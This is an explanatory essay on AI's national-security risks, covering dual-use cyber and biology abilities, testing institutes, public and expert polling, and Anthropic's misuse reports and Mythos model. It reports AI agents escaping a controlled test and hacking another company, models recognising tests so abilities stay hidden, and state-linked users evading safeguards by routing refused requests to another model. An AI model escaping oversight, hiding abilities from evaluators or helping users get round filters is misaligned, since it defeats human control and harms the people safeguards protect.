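# Public and expert discussion of AI's national-security risks

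## The security risks of AI and who discusses them

AI poses a national-security risk because it could help a state, group or individual do large-scale harm to a country, for example by attacking its computer systems, breaking the encryption that protects its data or working towards a biological weapon. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Governments and AI companies study the risk partly in public and partly in confidence, so the public, university scientists and officials with security clearances may know quite different things about it.

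### Dual-use

Most of the AI abilities that worry security officials are dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. The clearest example is finding flaws in software. Large programs contain mistakes, and some mistakes let an outsider take control of the computer. An AI model that finds them by reading the code can help maintainers fix them or help attackers break in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes a competition in which one AI system, working alone, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted.

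In biology, the ability in question is often ordinary laboratory help. A model that can explain why a virus culture failed speeds up work on vaccines, but it could also help someone grow the virus to hurt people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows.

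Good requests are hard to tell from bad ones because the wording may be identical. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test in which the company Scale AI gave roughly 30 frontier models 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous purposes. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dual-use. Refusing everything would be a poor remedy, since people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

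The danger of a new codebreaking method depends heavily on when it is found. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for checking that a message or website is authentic. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had found a better attack in about 60 hours. For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected amount of computation needed to recover the secret key by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. It endangered nobody's data because HAWK was still a candidate and not in use, and the competition exists to catch such weaknesses. If banks had already relied on HAWK, whoever found the attack first could have used it against them.

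### Security risks and other harms

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, where a person sets out to do harm; malfunctions, where the system goes wrong; and systemic risks, which come from AI's spread through society and the economy. National-security risks are mostly cases of malicious use serious enough to endanger a country, unlike voice-cloning fraud.

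Job loss is a systemic risk, while a chatbot that invents facts or a hiring tool that is biased against a group of applicants is malfunctioning. These harms may be grave, and on any given day they affect far more people than AI-assisted attacks on a country do. But outsiders can study them. Economists have employment figures, and anyone can send a hiring tool the same application twice under different names. Publishing the results doesn't teach anyone how to carry out an attack, whereas research on security risks is also read by the opponent.

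The line between security risks and other AI risks is not sharp. False information becomes a security matter when a foreign state spreads it on purpose, and Bengio and colleagues list state-linked groups that already use AI for this. People in the field also draw the line in different places. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, named three concerns: misuse, competition with other countries, and how well the US government uses the technology. Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, put autonomous weapons first among the near-term risks. Adam Segal, an analyst at the Council, added uncertainty itself, because a government that thinks it has a brief chance to stop a rival may do something foolish.

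Loss of control over AI is a different worry, since it requires no enemy. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree about it more than about almost anything else in the field. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction.

The risk of losing control of an AI system overlaps with the security risks. A system that resisted shutdown would need some of a hacker's skills, and a person with bad intentions could direct a system to escape oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) starts from a formula familiar to security planners, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. With powerful AI, these terms become harder to separate, because a weakness in the oversight of a system can turn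 the system into the threat. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The people called experts

Journalists and pollsters often refer to "AI experts". In this debate, the term covers at least five kinds of people, who look at different evidence.

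Machine-learning researchers at universities and independent institutes know how models learn and why a test score can mislead. They have found, for example, that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. These researchers can test any model on the market and are mostly free to publish, but they seldom get to examine what companies keep private, and their evidence quickly goes out of date. In February 2026, five months before the HAWK attack, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption, relying on research published before December 2025.

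Laboratory staff see models before they are released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary, called the dangers of unreleased models "invisible to the public, policymakers, and third-party auditors", which was probably a little too strong, since the US government was already testing some models before release. Staff also see what customers try to do, and much of the public evidence about state-linked hackers using AI comes from the companies' own security teams. But staff may lack knowledge of the field in which their model has just done something remarkable. Besides the HAWK attack, Anthropic's model produced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model took a week, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

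Security officials have access to intelligence reports on what foreign services are collecting, which groups have shown an interest in pathogens, and which government networks still run on old encryption. Governments often classify data on how states use AI in biology and chemistry, and Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason public estimates of the danger remain so uncertain. But officials depend largely on AI companies' cooperation to examine the models.

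Cryptographers and biologists outside the AI laboratories can judge whether a result matters in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack, for use on a future quantum computer, against the mathematics behind two US encryption standards. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers had concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking either one. Some biologists argue that a novice with excellent advice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Weapons treaties and security laws restrict the experiments that would show whether they are right, so researchers instead measure how much AI helps with harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

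Policy analysts in think tanks and universities know what laws and agencies can do, and they talk to everyone else involved. The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on workshops with more than 300 people, reports that economic officials tend to think about productivity, military planners about stability between states, biosecurity specialists about barriers to misuse, and civil-society groups about accountability and rights. Analysts are well placed to notice such differences, but most of what they know about the models themselves is second-hand.

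A statement that "experts" are alarmed or calm means little unless readers know who those experts are and what information they have had access to.

### The NSA, CAISI and AISI

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects government systems. It also sets encryption requirements for national security systems, which the NSA (2022) defines as networks that contain classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work.

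The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and had a third name by late October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with that third name, lists the center's duties as leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, looking for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and working with the intelligence agencies.

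The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models for the British government. According to ABC News, its American counterpart, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

### From classified briefing to newspaper

What these people tell one another and the public depends on the setting. Classified briefings are the most closed, open only to people with clearance and a need to know. Hours before Anthropic released its November papers, two members of the US House of Representatives, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing on AI and encryption with Anthropic, OpenAI and officials from three government bodies. MeriTalk could report the request and the questions, but only those who attend a classified briefing hear the answers.

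People speak freely at off-the-record, invitation-only meetings because nobody will quote them. The Aspen Strategy Group, which brings together former officials and business leaders, spent a week in such discussions of AI and national security in 2024. The political scientist Graham Allison took 50 pages of notes and published six short conclusions in *The National Insecurity of AI*. The first was that no one knows how likely the gravest risks are, or what to do about them. If he is right, the participants did not know some of what an outsider might imagine they were keeping secret.

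Confidential tests by CAISI, a government institute, produce harder evidence. When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI used to publish some results, but in August 2026 Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on particular systems. NIST is still taking public comments, until February 2027, on its draft advice about measuring uplift.

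A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, abilities and safeguards. Anyone can read it, and the developer largely decides what it includes. Bengio and colleagues found that the level of detail about biological and chemical tests varied, and that developers withheld some results entirely because they considered them too sensitive.

Hurd says that he held the first congressional hearings on AI, in 2016 or 2017, and that he had expected to talk about self-driving cars. A rise in cyberattacks did not worry him then. Committees are now arguing over the bodies that test AI. In June 2026, a House science panel advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

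The press is the most open channel, but for its best material it relies on people from more closed channels who are willing to talk. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

A single finding can be shared through several of these channels. Anthropic gave advance copies of its codebreaking work to the US government and industry partners, told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published in July. Even the NSA, whose work is mostly secret, publicly warned about AI and encryption that December, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. Closed discussions are therefore weak evidence that anyone is hiding the danger itself. However, a person may know that AI could help an attacker and still have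 no way to learn how near that danger is or what the tests found. This leaves open whether anyone keeps these risks from the public and, if so, who withholds which facts and why.

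## What the public and the experts think of AI

When the Pew Research Center put the same questions about AI to experts and the public, the experts were far more enthusiastic. This contradicts the common claim that the public is enthusiastic while the experts quietly worry. That claim mixes up four things: whether people use AI, whether they approve of it, which dangers come to mind when they think about it, and how much they know. Americans, for example, use AI more each year without liking it any better.

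### Use and approval

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from a third in the summer of 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. About a quarter used one every day. The share is higher under broader definitions of use. Only 27% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll a month later had never used AI, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In Pew's survey, 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not people ask for them.

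Approval of AI has not kept up. In the same Pew survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Other pollsters have found similar results. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade, and 18% expected a positive one. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, and 11% thought it was having a positive one.

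People who use AI do not necessarily approve of it, and this is clearest among young adults. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but 48% of those under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a similar pattern among registered voters in December 2025. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, but the share of young voters who were extremely or very worried about it had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters.

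People can find chatbots useful and still wish that the technology had arrived more slowly. Three in ten of Pew's respondents said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, half said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

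Several pollsters that repeat their questions have found opinion of AI getting worse. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026, HotHardware reported. It was 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University found that attitudes had cooled, especially among young adults, after improving for two years (Gallup, 2026). Nearly four in ten respondents said that AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

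Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Pew put the share at 63% in February. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put it at 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Between the two polls, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and big AI companies called for a slowdown. Reuters and Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about the slowdown. Since the share saying "too fast" hardly changed, that news cannot be the main reason people hold this view.

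Americans are unusually wary of AI, so American figures shouldn't stand for the public everywhere. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median across all the countries was 34%, and in South Korea it was 16%. Policy professionals also differ by region. In a survey of 301 people who make, influence or analyse public policy, described in Povaddo's *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026), 41% of the Americans called AI an existential threat to humanity, against 29% of the Europeans.

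### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

The best evidence on how experts and the public differ is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 U.S. adults in August 2024, using a panel recruited at random from residential addresses, and weighted the answers to match the population. It drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 of them who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI.

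| Share who say that... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| they are more concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| they are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
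| they are highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| they worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| they have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts are more enthusiastic about AI than the public, contrary to the common claim. The two groups differ widely on how much good AI will do and who will benefit, but they hardly differ on misinformation, bias and weak regulation. Some of the experts' optimism is understandable, since people who have built a career on AI have good reason to expect that it will benefit them.

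The experts also disagree among themselves. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked in business. Of the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The average therefore depends a good deal on who answered, and Pew could not correct for this because nobody has reliable figures for the make-up of the whole profession. Pew warns that the results represent only the experts who replied.

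More important for national security, these experts were not security specialists. The conferences covered research, business, policy, social science and ethics, and so few government employees replied that Pew could not report their answers separately. Someone who designs software for reading X-rays can reasonably expect AI to do the country good without knowing how a foreign intelligence service uses it. So although 56% of the experts expected a positive effect, the survey does not show whether people who study AI-assisted attacks are alarmed.

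The experts also gave their answers two years ago, well before the codebreaking results of 2026 and the escape of OpenAI's agents, and some of the optimists may have changed their minds. The public's answers to a similar question have barely changed, with 17% hopeful in 2024 and 16% in 2026.

### What security practitioners fear

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller and less rigorous survey of people closer to the subject. The survey, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Its 111 respondents were American practitioners, including current and former officials, military officers and technical specialists. Most (87%) had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

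The practitioners ranked the three biggest threats that AI posed to US national security. Adversarial misuse was in the top three for 72% of them (the questionnaire gave biological and cyber weapons as examples), and automated disinformation was for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of decisions from people to AI tied at 39%.

Many of them also take loss of control seriously. The median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 56 people gave both an estimate of that risk and the highest level they thought society should accept, and 61% of them put the risk at or above that level. But a majority put the chance that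 AI would drive humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%.

They are worried about AI but still want their own side to use it. Asked which functions stood to gain most from AI, 78% chose cybersecurity and defence and 73% chose intelligence analysis. Only 2% thought it offered the military no significant opportunities. These answers are further evidence that people can worry about AI and still approve of it.

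The survey has considerable limits. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already cared about the risks of AI were probably more likely to take part, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. More than half of the respondents named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, while only 16% named cybersecurity, 16% intelligence, and 15% chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Everyone saw the possible answers in the same order, which can favour those near the top. The Future of Life Institute, which partnered on the survey and funded it, also published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The finding that 72% of respondents named misuse is a useful sign of what well-placed people talk about, but not an estimate of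 opinion across the American security establishment.

In a survey for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, described in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, 272 international AI experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons at 21% by 2030. Different definitions help explain why this sounds even gloomier than the practitioners' answers. In the MIT survey, a catastrophe meant either mass casualties or losses of more than $100 billion, and a severe cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anyone. The practitioners were judging the chance of 10 million deaths.

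### Cyberattack, war and biological weapons

The public is as alarmed as the experts when pollsters ask specifically about cyberattacks. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in every age group and on both sides of politics. Fewer saw a high risk of widespread job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), growing inequality (54%) or human extinction (33%). In the practitioners' survey, 90% of those who answered the cybersecurity questions rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a high or critical risk. The two surveys used different scales, but both groups put hacking at or near the top.

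In polling by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely (Semafor, *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*, 2025). Only 37% thought AI would improve national security.

In September 2026, when newspapers were full of warnings about AI escaping its makers' control, Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same order from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month. The practitioners had also ranked misuse first, well ahead of people gradually ceding control to AI.

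Public opinion on using AI in war is less settled. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults, 48% said AI should never be used to pick military targets, 24% were open to the idea and 28% were unsure (The Daily Star, *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*). By March 2026, a slight majority opposed this use and 36% supported it (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). Between the two polls, reports came out that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran, which may have led some undecided people to take a side. Part of the change may also come from the wording, since saying that something should never happen is stronger than opposing it.

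The practitioners and the public appear to agree on the principle of human control. Among the practitioners, 56% would forbid AI to use lethal force without human authorisation, and 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten members of the public said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

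These polls provide very little information about views on biological weapons. The Pulse of NH gives figures from the October poll for five dangers, and biological weapons are not among them. The practitioners' main ranking puts biological and cyber weapons in the same answer, so nobody can tell how many of the 72% were thinking of each. Biological weapons are the danger that officials most often mention alongside cyberattack, but public and expert opinion on them are the hardest to compare.

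### How wording changes the answers

All the figures on hacking and job losses come from lists that a pollster supplied. People give quite different answers in their own words. When Fox News asked voters in June 2026 to describe their feelings about AI, 14% called it innovative or helpful and another 14% called it a bad idea, according to *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. One in ten said they were afraid or that AI was dangerous. Threats to jobs came up in 5% of answers and the potential for abuse in 3%. Fox News reported no category for hacking, war or biological weapons.

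The comparison with the October list is rough, because describing a feeling differs from rating a risk. Still, 5% against 65% for job losses is a big difference, and surely not everyone who rates a risk as high worries about it much. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from Pew's February survey. Asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

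Open-ended questions and questions with set answers can show opposite trends. The share of voters who described themselves as afraid of AI, or called it dangerous, fell from 16% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. But the share who told Fox News they were extremely or very worried rose by 7 points, to 63%, over the two years to December 2025. Perhaps people who now use AI every week have other things to say about it besides that it frightens them, but still choose "very worried" when a pollster offers that answer.

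Questions about human extinction show how much the choice of answers matters. Within about a month in the autumn of 2026, three pollsters asked about it:

- The research firm Public First, working for Politico, found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, as Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported.
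- Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.
- In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

A newspaper could use these polls to report that 17% of Americans fear the end of humanity, or that 73% do. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reached its majority by counting everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. The strongest answers were similar across the polls: 37% chose "almost certainly" or "significant" in the first, 38% were very concerned in the second, and 33% saw a high risk in the third. Roughly a third of Americans seem to hold this fear firmly, and the rest of the total depends on how a pollster counts people who are mildly uneasy.

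Leaving out the middle option has a similar effect on approval. Pew let people answer that AI's effect on society would be equally positive and negative. 31% chose that answer, and only 16% gave a positive one. The October poll reported only "good" and "bad", and 42% called AI good for society. These results therefore don't show that approval more than doubled between February and October.

Opinions on policy shift in the same way. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and the rest didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% preferred to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News reports that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe development mattered more than staying ahead,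 and 23% said the opposite. Many people evidently want both, so a poll that asks about only one will make the public look either hawkish or cautious.

### Approval, risks or information

Experts who speak at AI conferences approve of AI more than the American public does. Whether security practitioners also like it more than the public does is unknown, because nobody asked them Pew's questions. They are certainly worried about AI, but so is the public, which doesn't fit the story that experts hide their fears from cheerful citizens.

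The gap between the public's and security practitioners' views of AI's risks depends on whether someone names the risk. When a pollster mentions hacking, most of the public agrees that the danger is serious. Unprompted, people talk about whether AI is useful, whether it is a bad idea, and to a lesser extent about jobs. Security practitioners think about hostile states and weapons for a living, so the two groups probably differ more in what they pay attention to than in what they believe. The public may even be more alarmed than practitioners about extinction. A third of Americans call the risk high, while most of the practitioners put it below 1%. This comparison is shaky, though, because a member of the public might well call a 1% chance of extinction "high".

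A gap in information is the most plausible of the three, but it is also the one that surveys measure worst. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults said they had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and 96% said they knew at least a little. But someone may have heard a lot from advertisements and films without knowing whether a current model can hack into a bank. None of these polls tested whether people knew what evaluators had found, or how close a particular danger was. In March, 76% of Americans told Quinnipiac that businesses were not open enough about how they used AI, which shows that people feel uninformed but not what information they lack.

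The practitioners' written comments suggest that access to government secrets does not solve the problem. Many thought that the national-security community underestimated the pace of AI, and one wrote that "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others complained that the government had too little technical expertise and no independent way to test the systems it bought, so it relied on what companies told it. They were split on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI with human-level abilities in all fields, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. If these practitioners are right, the people who know most about a new model are those who have tested it, and many officials with security clearances, like the public, have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do.

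## Which information about AI's security risks becomes public

Experts discuss AI's security risks publicly in general terms but share few details. The news in 2026 often reported that AI could help hackers. But very few people outside a handful of companies and agencies know which systems a particular model broke into during a test, or how much the people running the test helped it.

### Five kinds of information

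It helps to separate five kinds of information about a risk. Take the danger that AI will help thieves rob a bank:

- that the risk exists: AI models can find flaws in banking software
- how large and near it is: how often a model succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and whether criminals already have a model as good
- the evidence: the tests, incidents and intelligence reports behind the estimate
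- the method: where the flaw is and how to get in through it
- the rules and people that decide what happens next: who may hold back a model, by what standard, and who can overrule them

People can publish some information about an AI security risk and withhold the rest. For example, if AI could help a thief exploit a flaw in a bank's security, the thief would most need the flaw's exact location, which is of little use to the bank's customers. It would help customers much more to know whether such attacks are likely this year or in ten years, and who is responsible for preventing them.

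The most convincing proof that a model has found a security flaw is the flaw itself, so anyone who withholds an attack method usually has to withhold some of the evidence too. Outsiders must then take the size of the danger partly on trust.

### Public warnings

Experts have publicly warned for years that AI could be dangerous. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to a Verge article reposted by techyes, the signatories included the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI. The third, Yann LeCun, had not signed when the article appeared. The statement was too short to explain how likely extinction was, when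 it might happen or why the signatories thought it was possible.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 is far more informative. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they also give test results, such as how o3 scored compared with virology specialists, and explain where the evidence is limited.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's founders, and vice-presidents at Meta and Google among the signatories. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's capacity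 to understand or control them. Readers had evidence beyond the signatories' word, because OpenAI had disclosed the escape of its own agents a week earlier.

According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years doing research at the two companies. His main worry was AI that improves itself, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that there would "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". The post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views within about a day. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon says he left two months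 before he would have received any shares. This is relevant because sceptics often suspect AI employees of exaggerating the technology's power to raise the value of their shares.

Coxon's word "soon" is a claim about how near the danger is, and readers cannot check it. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he had probably seen things that outsiders had not. That is a reason to trust him, but it is weaker evidence than a test result.

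It is wrong to claim that experts are quiet about whether AI is dangerous, though the claim has slightly more merit when it is about national security risks. The 2023 statement, the July statement and Coxon's resignation were mainly about losing control of AI, and of the four examples only Bengio and colleagues discuss people using it as a weapon at length. Famous warnings also do not show how widely experts agree, since researchers who think a risk is small rarely resign over it or collect signatures.

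### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish most of their evidence in system cards. Anthropic published one when it announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026. In *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, the lawyer and former judge Katherine Forrest praised the "clarity and specificity" of Anthropic's findings. She also compared them with a claim she had often heard when sentencing defendants. They would say that the offence they had pleaded guilty to was their only one, which was sometimes true, but sometimes it was only the first for which they had been caught.

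The comparison fits system cards fairly well. Testers can report only the behaviour they happened to observe, so a card may understate what a model can do even if the testers are completely honest.

Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports. The contents list of one shows that its discussion of producing known chemical and biological weapons starts with how someone might use a model to cause harm, then covers the models' current abilities and the safeguards. The safeguards include filters that work during a conversation, later monitoring, limits on access, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. Judging by the page numbers, the part on abilities takes up about two pages, and the part on safeguards is longer. Readers can learn a fair amount about how the company tries to stop misuse, but less about what would happen if it failed.

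### Anthropic's report on misuse

Misuse reports show what attackers actually try to do with a model, rather than what a test suggests it could do for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations ranging from espionage to dating fraud that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

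The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that might help vaccine developers but might also make the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

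Claude's usefulness varied widely in the other cases. One researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. Because the filters blocked this subject on the stronger models, the researcher had to use the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned toxins with possible medical uses, and the filters hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

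Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, as well as the specific biological agents and techniques, though it did name some viruses. The missing details are mostly ones that a specialist would want. To explain the omissions, the company says that the people involved are working scientists, that it does not assert they meant any harm, and that naming them or their laboratories could put them in danger. It does not give the risk of someone copying the research as its reason.

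The same publication gives much more detail about hackers and conventional weapons than about the biological cases. It locates a group developing guided rockets in northern Yemen and says the group's test flight apparently failed. It links a hacking operation against more than 20 organisations to Russian espionage, gives one operator's online alias and names the malicious programs. It also lists the web domains used in the dating fraud. A company that learns a hostile server's domain can block it the same day, but most readers could not use a description of a technique for altering viruses to protect themselves. It therefore makes sense that the biological cases are the vaguest.

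The publication does little to settle how large the biological danger is. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company presents its five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, and expressly not as evidence that an attack is imminent. Because it chose the most notable cases, they do not show how common such misuse is. Outsiders cannot check its judgements, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

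Newspapers made the cases sound more definite. Volz wrote in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company had disrupted "several potential plots", though he added that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. A plot requires someone who means harm, which Anthropic declined to assert.

### Mythos: the limited release and the briefings

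Anthropic's Mythos model is the best example of how differently the five kinds of information become public. The existence of the danger was public from the start, because Anthropic said in April 2026 that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It gave more than 40 companies and other organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first.

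Who had access was less clear. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have access, although it helps protect US banks and power plants. The NSA was already using the model. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but the briefing did not let the agency look for flaws itself.

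The organisations that did have access to Mythos later provided a good deal of evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos had helped it fix more than 400 security bugs in April alone, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*. Anthropic later said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, counted 2,000 bugs in its own most important systems, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can judge the model's power much better from these figures than from any warning.

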